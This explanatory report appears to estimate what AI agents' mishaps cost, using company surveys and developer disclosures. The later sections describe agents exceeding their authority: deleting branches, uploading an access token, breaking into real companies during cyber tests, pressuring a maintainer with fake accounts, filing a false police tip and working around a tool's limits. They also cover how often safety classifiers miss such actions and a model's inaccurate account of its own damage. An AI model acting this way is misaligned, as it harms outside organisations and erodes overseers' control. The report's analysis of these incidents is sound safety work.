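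Comparing public databases can't reveal mishaps that never became public. If a company's agent deletes a table, an engineer restores it and nobody outside hears of it, the event won't appear in either catalogue. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about the duplicates in AIR, and they cite NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems as a precedent. NASA also warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

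A better estimate of the number of incidents would not be enough to calculate the total loss, which also requires an average loss per incident. AIR is the only one of these catalogues with a dedicated field for the amount lost, and it found too few figures to use that field. None of the catalogues has the number of tasks that agents performed, which is needed to calculate a rate per task.

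## What do company surveys say about losses?

The losses reported in company surveys are far larger than those in any public case. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm EY estimated the combined AI losses of 975 large companies at $4.3 billion. But none of the main surveys separates accidents by AI agents from attacks, bad advice and other AI problems. Most of the sponsors also sell something meant to prevent such losses. The results vary so widely that they probably depend at least as much on how the questions were worded as on what happened to the companies.

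### How EY arrived at $4.3 billion

In the summer of 2025, EY ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 99% of the companies had lost money through "AI-related risks" and 64% had lost more than $1 million. Companies that lost money lost an average of $4.4 million. EY put the total at $4.3 billion, or about $4.4 million per respondent. Sterling's Reuters article, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*, put it at $4.4 billion, or about $4.5 million per respondent.

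That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the average itself. EY compares companies that lost more than $10 million with those that lost $1 million or less, so the executives probably picked a range instead of entering a sum. Calculating an average from ranges means choosing a value for each range. In the table below, the 1%, the 35% and the combined 64% above $1 million follow from EY's results. The split of that 64% and all the dollar values are assumptions.

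| Loss | Share of companies | Lowest values | Middle values | Higher top value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Up to $1 million | 35% | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 million to $10 million | 49% | $1 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Over $10 million | 15% | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| **Average per company with a loss** | | **$2.0 million** | **$4.4 million** | **$7.4 million** |
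| **Total for 975 companies** | | **$1.9 billion** | **$4.3 billion** | **$7.2 billion** |

The middle values reproduce both of EY's figures, though other combinations of values would too. With the middle values, every loss in the top range counts as exactly $10 million, which would fit EY's description of its estimate as conservative. The same survey answers could also give a total of $1.9 billion or $7.2 billion.

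Agents probably didn't cause most of these losses. The most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57% of companies), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%), all of which can happen without an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* lists high energy use among the main problems at British companies. The extra electricity may be a real cost, but it isn't a mishap if the system was working as intended.

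Agents were also still fairly new to large companies when EY ran its survey. *The state of AI in 2025*, a McKinsey survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), found that nearly two-thirds of respondents' organisations had not begun to scale AI across the business. Only 23% were scaling agents anywhere in the business, according to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*. McKinsey surveyed a different group from EY, but agents still seem unlikely to have caused losses at 99% of companies.

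The 99% figure is itself a reason for doubt, because when nearly everyone answers yes, respondents may be counting the ordinary costs of adopting a new technology. The results by country don't help much. EY (2025) reported losses at 98% of its 100 British respondents, with an average loss of $3.9 million, and a separate EY (2025) release reported losses at every company surveyed in Singapore, where the sample was 30 executives.

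EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in April and May 2026. This is EY's newest US survey, but it can't serve as an update because it belongs to a different series, which covers only the United States and includes government and the public sector.

### A much smaller estimate from similar companies

The Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of the IT services company Infosys, surveyed a similar group a few months before EY did. Its report, *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), covers 1,502 executives surveyed in March and April 2025 in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, also at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Of these executives, 95% reported at least one of eight kinds of AI problem in the previous two years, such as privacy violations, inaccurate predictions or system failures. The average financial loss was about $800,000 over the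 two years.

Infosys published its answer ranges, so others can check its average. The midpoints below are a guess at how Infosys calculated it, and the value for the top range is an assumption.

| Loss over two years | Share of respondents | Value used | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or not disclosed | 6% | $0 | $0 |
| Under $100,000 | 15% | $50,000 | $7,500 |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 27% | $300,000 | $81,000 |
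| $500,000 to $1 million | 26% | $750,000 | $195,000 |
| $1 million to $2 million | 18% | $1.5 million | $270,000 |
| Over $2 million | 8% | $2.5 million | $200,000 |
| **All respondents** | **100%** | | **$753,500** |

Dividing $753,500 by the 94% who reported a loss gives about $802,000, which matches the published average. Infosys put the total for the whole sample at $750 million to $1.5 billion. Counting every loss at the bottom of its range gives the lower figure, and the upper figure fits if every loss is counted at the top of its range and the largest losses at about $3 million each.

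EY found that 64% of companies had lost more than $1 million, while Infosys found that 26% had. Infosys's average loss, spread over two years, is about $400,000 a year. EY's average is 11 times that if its figure covers a single year, as Infosecurity Magazine reported for the British companies. Similar companies can't have differed that much within a few months, so differences in the surveys' questions must explain most of the gap. Infosys set out to measure only lost revenue and added costs from AI that had unintended consequences. It left out legal fines and the cost of data breaches. Breaking the rules was the most common problem on EY's list.

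The executives may not have followed that distinction. Of the 1,420 who answered a question about types of damage, 77% (about 1,090) named a financial loss. But 94% of all 1,502 respondents (about 1,410) put a sum on their losses, so about 320 people gave an amount without having named a financial loss. One answer option was "no monetary penalties", which may have led some of them to count the fines that Infosys meant to exclude.

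Infosys also extrapolated its results to $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year for "all businesses" worldwide. That is less than EY's total for 975 companies. It is also only about four times the annual loss in Infosys's own sample, enough to cover about 5,700 companies of the same size but not every business in the world. Neither the worldwide figure nor the sample total should be used to estimate what agents have cost.

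### Security incidents involving agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, asked specifically about agents in an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the resulting report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers, according to its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

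Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists five consequences, and a respondent could evidently report more than one:

- exposure of data, 61%
- disruption to operations, 43%
- unintended actions in business processes, 41%
- financial loss, 35%
- delays to services, 31%

These are shares of the organisations that had an incident, as The Paypers makes clear, and not of everyone who answered. The share of all respondents with an agent-related financial loss is therefore:

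65% × 35% = 22.75%

That is about 95 of the 418, or fewer than one in four. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post on Token Security's website, wrongly reported the 35% as "one in three enterprises".

According to Simko, respondents were counting security incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow" and their "direct or indirect" costs. An automated script with no AI in it might count as an autonomous workflow. An attacker's theft of an agent's password would also count as an incident, and an afternoon of staff time after a false alarm might count as a cost.

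Unintended actions are the closest of the five to a mishap, and they affected 41% of the organisations with an incident, or about 111 respondents. The published figures don't include how many of those 111 were also among the 95 with a financial loss. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 95, so even a survey about agents barely narrows down how many mishaps were costly.

In a second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, this time with the agent security company Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 18 percentage points fewer than in the first survey. Zenity (2026) gives the sample as 445 IT and security professionals. With samples of this size, chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. The mention of autonomous workflows may explain part of it, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company.

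Respondents may also be unable to tell whether an agent was responsible for an incident. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Some incidents blamed on agents may have been human errors, and some agent errors may have been attributed to employees.

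### WitnessAI's yearly costs and worst incidents

WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring companies' use of AI, published the highest annual costs. For its report *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), The Harris Poll surveyed 300 senior US executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees between 11 May and 1 June 2026. Of these, 86% reported investigating at least one "AI-related security or operational incident" in the previous 12 months. Like the Alliance's definition, this includes attacks as well as accidents. It also includes incidents involving AI that isn't an agent.

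In answer to two further questions, 21% of respondents put the financial impact of their most significant incident at $1 million or more, and 43% put the total cost of all incidents in the year at $2 million or more. The costs included legal fees, repairs, fines and lost intellectual property.

These answers are consistent only if many companies had several expensive incidents. If the percentages refer to all 300 executives, 129 reported yearly costs of at least $2 million, but only 63 reported a worst incident of at least $1 million. That leaves at least 66 companies whose incidents each cost less than $1 million, so each must have had at least three to reach $2 million.

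About 22% of the executives reported yearly costs of $10 million or more, but only 9% reported a single incident of $5 million or more. At least 13%, or 39 companies, must therefore have reached $10 million without any incident of $5 million or more, so they too must have had at least three incidents each.

WitnessAI's report is inconsistent about what the 43% is a share of. It is a share of "those surveyed" in the key findings, but of those who reported incidents on a later page. If the later page is right, the 43% would number 111 instead of 129, and at least 48 companies must have had three or more incidents. *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) treats the figure as a share of everyone surveyed.

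If losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total, a company's worst incident should usually account for a good part of its yearly cost. It would then be surprising for so many companies to have several costly incidents and no very large one. The number of incidents at each company would show whether the answers are plausible, but WitnessAI published only the share that had at least one. Another possibility is that executives included other spending when asked for a yearly total. In the same survey, 30% said that poorly governed AI had led to cost overruns, which are easy to mistake for the cost of an incident.

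WitnessAI also asked how much revenue would be at risk from penalties if unmanaged AI, such as a rogue agent, exposed sensitive data. The most common answer, from 36% of respondents, was 3% to 5% of annual revenue, or $30 million to $50 million for a company with revenue of $1 billion. This is a forecast of a penalty for an event that may never happen, not an actual loss, and executives' forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was about half the share that had expected it a year earlier.

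### Two surveys that both arrive at 23%

GoTo, which sells communications and IT support software, published a survey on 19 May 2026 and announced it in *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* (2026). The research firm Workplace Intelligence questioned 1,250 office workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries between November 2025 and January 2026. According to GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), 23% of the IT decision-makers said that AI mistakes had "financially impacted their company", 25% said that mistakes had harmed customers or clients, and 16% said that mistakes had seriously disrupted operations. Some respondents may be in more than one of these groups.

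961 Today reported the 23% as "direct financial losses or impacts". GoTo's own wording doesn't mention direct losses, and it would cover a customer who left over a badly written email. The survey asked about AI mistakes in general, so it would also count an employee who pasted a chatbot's wrong figure into a price quotation, even though no agent was involved.

The Alliance's figures also imply that about 23% of respondents had a financial loss, but the match doesn't confirm either number:

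| | Cloud Security Alliance | GoTo |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | IT and security professionals | IT decision-makers |
| Systems | Agents and autonomous workflows | Any AI |
| Events | Security incidents, including attacks | Mistakes by AI |
| Period | Previous 12 months | No period given |
| Consequence | Direct or indirect financial cost | A financial impact |

Agents are only one kind of AI, so GoTo's share should be larger if the surveys otherwise measured the same thing. Including attacks raises the Alliance's figure, and the open-ended period raises GoTo's. The two figures may match only because such differences happened to cancel out. Surveys have also published so many percentages about AI failures that some pair was likely to match.

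### Why the percentages are so far apart

The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launching it. At the low end, McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations had had an AI incident, according to *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, a summary by the software vendor Oriserve.

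| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |
| Infosys Knowledge Institute | At least one of eight kinds of AI problem in two years | 95% |
| WitnessAI | An AI-related security or operational incident in 12 months | 86% |
| Sinch | A customer-facing agent withdrawn or shut down | 74% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | A security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in 12 months | 65% |
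| McKinsey, reported by CX Today | At least one negative consequence of AI | 51% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| GoTo | An AI mistake with a financial impact | 23% |
| McKinsey, reported by Oriserve | An AI incident | 8% |

The share of respondents reporting a financial loss in EY's survey is higher than the share reporting any incident in most of the other surveys. If the surveys measured the same thing, losses should be rarer than incidents, because some incidents cost nothing. Respondents asked about an "incident" may think of a serious event that required formal follow-up, while those asked about "AI-related risks" could include almost any disappointing result.

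A sponsor's interest can affect a survey even if nobody falsifies an answer. A company that sells protection chooses the questions, decides how serious an event has to be to count, and picks which results to headline. Simko's post ends with a description of Token Security's product, and EY advises companies on the kind of controls linked to smaller losses in its survey. McKinsey, whose figures are lower, has an interest too, because it sells advice on AI. All of these surveys come from companies, consultancies or an industry body, and none from a statistical office or a university.

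People also choose whether to take part, and those whose company has had an agent incident may be more likely to respond. Suppose a pollster invites 10,000 companies, of which 2,000 have had an incident. If 8% of those 2,000 respond and only 2% of the other 8,000 do, the pollster gets 160 answers from each group. The survey would then show an incident rate of 50% when the real rate was 20%. A larger sample would reduce chance variation but wouldn't correct this bias. The stated margins of error, 5 percentage points for WitnessAI's survey and 4 for EY's US survey, cover only chance variation.

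Many of the sums are probably guesses. Only 46% of WitnessAI's respondents said that their chief financial officer actively models the risks and returns of AI. Top executives were also more likely than vice presidents to report a worst incident of $1 million or more (28% versus 18%). The executives may see bills that vice presidents don't, or they may know less about the details. The two groups may also work at different companies, and with only 100 top executives and 200 vice presidents, the gap could be partly chance.

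Some biases make reported losses too low. In the Alliance's survey with Token Security, 82% of respondents had discovered agents that they hadn't known about, and companies can't report losses from agents they haven't found. GoTo found that 14% of employees had reported an AI error to a manager and been told to keep quiet. On the other hand, 17% admitted to blaming AI for their own mistakes. The net effect of these biases on the loss figures is unknown.

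Better monitoring can make a company look worse. Among the companies with the most mature oversight in Sinch's survey, 81% had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% overall. Sinch's chief product officer said that such companies see failures sooner. That is plausible, but it also flatters customers who buy more controls. Infosys found that companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams, perhaps partly because they ran more projects and noticed more problems.

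Other results, by contrast, link better controls to lower losses. EY found that companies with losses above $10 million had an average of 4.5 of ten recommended controls in place, while those with losses of $1 million or less had 6.4. Infosys reported 39% lower incident costs per project at the companies that best met its standards, but only 25 companies were in that group. None of these comparisons shows that controls reduce losses, since the companies also differed in size, in how much AI they used and in how closely they looked for losses.

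### What the surveys can still show

The surveys are good evidence that many losses never become public. In the Alliance's survey of 418 people, about 95 reported an agent-related financial loss in a single year. Kumar and colleagues' registry lists only 34 harmful mishaps by generative agents from more than four years. If only a third of the 95 losses came from mishaps (an assumed share), that would be 32 cases, nearly as many as in the registry. Some respondents may work for the same company or have misjudged the cause, but these errors would have to be very large to explain the gap between actual and publicly recorded mishaps, because the 418 respondents represent a tiny fraction of the organisations that use agents.

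Infosys's survey also gives a rough idea of how losses are distributed. Over two years, 68% of respondents reported a loss of less than $1 million. With the midpoints used above, the 26% who lost more than $1 million account for 62% of the total. Their true share could be higher, because the top range has no upper limit and a loss of $50 million would count as $2.5 million. Most companies' losses from AI therefore seem modest for their size, and an estimate of the total depends heavily on the minority with larger losses, for which the survey gives the least detail.

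Repeating a question in the same words each year could show a trend, even if each year's figure is wrong, provided the pollster recruits people the same way. GoTo did this for misuse of AI, which 54% of employees admitted to in its 2025 edition and 70% in 2026. The Alliance's 65% and 47% come from different surveys, so the difference between them doesn't show whether agents are becoming safer or more dangerous.

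No survey reports what share of AI losses came from agents' mishaps, so the survey figures can't show how much those mishaps cost. If mishaps made up 1% of losses, Infosys's average of about $400,000 a year would imply $4,000 per company, and EY's average of about $4.4 million would imply $44,000. If they made up 10%, the amounts would be $40,000 and $440,000.

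## What have AI developers disclosed about their own agents?

AI developers' logs show each command an agent ran, including mistakes that nobody outside the company noticed. Anthropic has published several figures from such logs, including a few of the denominators for calculating rates that the public databases lack. These figures count commands, sessions and test runs, and none is an amount of money.

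### Deleted branches and an uploaded token

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from it:

- An agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, the separate lines of work in a shared code store.
- An agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster.
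- An agent attempted migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production database.

Anthropic blames all three on overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative its user hadn't intended. In another case adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's, and tried to delete it.

The costs were probably small but are hard to judge from these descriptions. Engineers can often restore a deleted branch from a colleague's copy, and replacing a token takes minutes if nobody has misused it. The word "attempting" leaves open whether the migrations ran, so that case may be a near miss. Anthropic doesn't say how many entries the log has or how much work its agents did in the same period, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

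Anthropic also collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It used them to test a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to let an agent's command run. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those that people overlook.

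### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the decision.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic compared the answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands. Some of the numbers below come from Anthropic, and the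 rest are calculated from those by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier. Requiring both to approve a command would have helped little, since the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

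The comparison is probably less favourable to auto mode in ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own code, and a developer whose customer database is at risk may read more carefully. Real mistakes can also be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. In most of the publicised deletions, the agent reportedly ran a normal command on the wrong target. The classifier's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions may be closer to what a user would experience, though it was measured on an earlier version and a small sample. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

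Every tester saw a dangerous command by design. The study therefore measures how often a check fails after an agent proposes one, but not how often agents propose them.

### Flagged sessions from customers

Anthropic studied customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model scored the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 and leaking a company's entire source code rates a 10. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

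Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions, so outsiders can't use these figures to calculate a rate of harm per session.

The missing numbers could reverse the comparison. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, perhaps because automatic sessions run longer. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would have contained a serious harmful action. Auto mode might still be safer per task if its longer sessions completed more tasks. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't.

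Anthropic has published a few rates with a clearer denominator. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety report on its model Mythos Preview, says automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates look tiny partly because a completion is a small unit of work. If a task took 200 completions, one circumvention per 10,000 completions would affect about one task in 50. The rates also exclude anything the monitoring failed to detect.

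A figure from a customer needs similar care. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a command that auto mode blocked. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. But in its earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, false alarms alone would affect nearly as many sessions if each had 25 actions:

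1 − 0.996^25 ≈ 9.5%

### From harmful actions to losses

Even a complete rate of harmful actions would not show how often agents caused losses, because the severity score describes only what an agent did. The loss also depends on other factors, such as whether a backup existed. The deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, would presumably have scored at least 7 whether or not its hosting company could restore the data.

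The number of harmful actions can also fall without much change in the total loss. Suppose that 1,000 sessions each contain an action scoring 7 or more, with these invented costs:

| Outcome | Sessions | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored from a backup within an hour | 900 | $80 | $72,000 |
| A day of disruption | 99 | $6,500 | $643,500 |
| Permanent loss of a company's records | 1 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
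| **All** | **1,000** | | **$2,715,500** |

Preventing 500 of the cheap cases would halve the rate of harmful actions but reduce the loss by only $40,000, or about 1.5%. Preventing the one expensive case would reduce the loss by almost three-quarters but barely change the rate. Anthropic says the gap between manual and automatic approval held at every severity level it tested, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did not publish the shares for the highest scores.

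The same article describes three near misses inside Anthropic. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. In the third, which could have been the most expensive, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software, and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

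Auto mode blocked all three. If the deletions had destroyed ten hours of work on 300 GPUs (both numbers are invented), the lost computing would have been worth about $4,000 to $15,000, at the prices per GPU hour that experts used to value OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic chose these examples to show the safeguard working, and it did not give a comparable list of harmful actions that auto mode had let through.

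### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI disclosed that break-in on 21 July 2026, which led Anthropic to search its own records (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, the company found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

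The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Nobody meant to harm the three organisations, so the events fit the definition of a mishap, although the agents had been instructed to attack a target.

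In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

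Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest had happened in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two that it managed to reach that month had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

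The July search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

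The rate was much higher in tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It also says that no harm resulted.

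| Records examined | Runs that affected outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 AISI test runs | 9 | About one in 5 |
| 141,006 Anthropic test runs | 6 | One in 23,501 |
| About 481 million Anthropic records | 7 | About one in 69 million |

The two Anthropic rates are based on nearly the same events, but they differ by a factor of almost 3,000 because the larger search included many records in which this kind of accident was unlikely or impossible. None of the three rates applies to ordinary customers, since the models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards and had been told to break into something.

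### What changed between July and September

Anthropic later disclosed more damage as well as more incidents. In July it reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a company's database. According to a graphic in the September report, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deletion can raise the cost of an incident, because restoring records can take far more work than changing passwords and may be impossible without a backup.

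Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that it was not, and had been reckless. It said it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs. Self-reports were also unreliable in the SaaStr case, where the agent's account of the damage was wrong.

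In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat encouraging that the research model stopped on its own. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same record, the model kept attacking in most runs. The company that owned the application may therefore have avoided a larger loss by luck.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended higher-risk training for several weeks. It hasn't given a dollar figure for the delay. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but that effort began in April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, so their wages shouldn't be counted in the cost of the response.

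### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police department collects tips from the public. The model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the listed murders.

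The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date as 7 October. Staff then found the tip in the website's records. It was labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

In an angry public statement, the department said, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers." It told technology companies to take every appropriate step to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the department also objected to the months of silence. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*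 (2026).

Detectives on the murder investigation did not follow up the tip because it had been labelled as spam, which Anthropic had no control over. The direct effect was probably a few hours of staff time in October, spent finding the record and dealing with the publicity. The news may also have distressed the victim's relatives. A more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person.

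Anthropic published its own account two days after contacting the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases it had found into four kinds:

- running commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that normally requires an access token or a fee
- getting around the limits of the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

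Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company then cut off live web access in all its internal tests.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may be right, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. At least one of the four kinds of case could involve a direct financial loss. If an agent obtained data without paying the fee, and Anthropic would otherwise have bought it, the owner lost that fee.

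### Disclosures by other developers

Besides disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published six reports in September 2026 of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. Some of these reports may describe behaviour that harmed nobody. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including Australian government sites, while looking for information.

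Replit's chief executive confirmed the SaaStr deletion after the customer had posted about it, and Amazon explained its outages after newspapers had reported them. Such replies can correct the public record, but they don't reveal new cases. A developer can do that by searching its own logs and publishing what it finds, as Anthropic did, though this can make it look worse than a competitor that never searched.

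### How far to trust a company's own account

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the auto mode study. The feature lets agents work longer without interruption, and the article announcing it also promotes the extra work that customers get done. The numbers may still be accurate. The experiment with testers is fairly convincing because Anthropic published the counts, and they are consistent with each other. The comparison of customers' sessions is much weaker because Anthropic didn't publish the counts behind it.

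The incident reports are more credible on whether something went wrong, because Anthropic gained little from admitting that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Neither the police nor the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had known about the break-ins. Without the disclosures, these cases would probably never have entered a public database. Anthropic's judgements about severity deserve more caution, since the company chose the wording and revised its July account within six weeks.

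Outside investigators can reduce this problem. AISI published its own findings about its tests, and Anthropic has agreed to open its records and staff to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The initial agreement covers eight weeks and can be extended.

Even full access to a developer's logs would not reveal what a mishap cost someone outside the company. Anthropic's records can show which credentials its agent took from the security company, but not how many hours that company's staff spent replacing them, checking for further damage and reassuring customers. Those hours would be in the security company's own records, if anyone wrote them down.

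## Why are cost figures so scarce and tilted towards dramatic cases?

The cost of an agent's mishap becomes public only if somebody notices the mishap, traces it to the agent, adds up the loss and publishes the sum. For most mishaps, this probably never happens. The loss from a deleted company database is more likely to be published than the losses from a hundred small billing errors, so the published cases are few and unusually severe. They are a poor guide to the cost of a typical mishap and can't show the total cost of the small ones.

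### From a mishap to a published figure

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage funnel into public incident databases. The harm has to be detectable. Somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

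The bias towards dramatic mishaps compounds from one stage to the next. Suppose a minor mishap has a 50% chance of passing each of six stages and a dramatic one has a 90% chance (both figures are invented). The minor one would reach the database 1.6% of the time and the dramatic one 53% of the time, making the dramatic one 34 times as likely to appear. Cost figures are rarer still, because somebody also has to calculate the loss.

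Some mishaps are missing from the cost figures because nobody notices them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, points out that agents often fail silently. An agent may keep running and produce plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. Suppose the furniture rental firm's agent charges $6 too little for delivery on 2,000 invoices. The firm loses $12,000, but nothing stops working and no customer has a reason to complain. Even a break-in can go unnoticed, as it did at the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July 2026.

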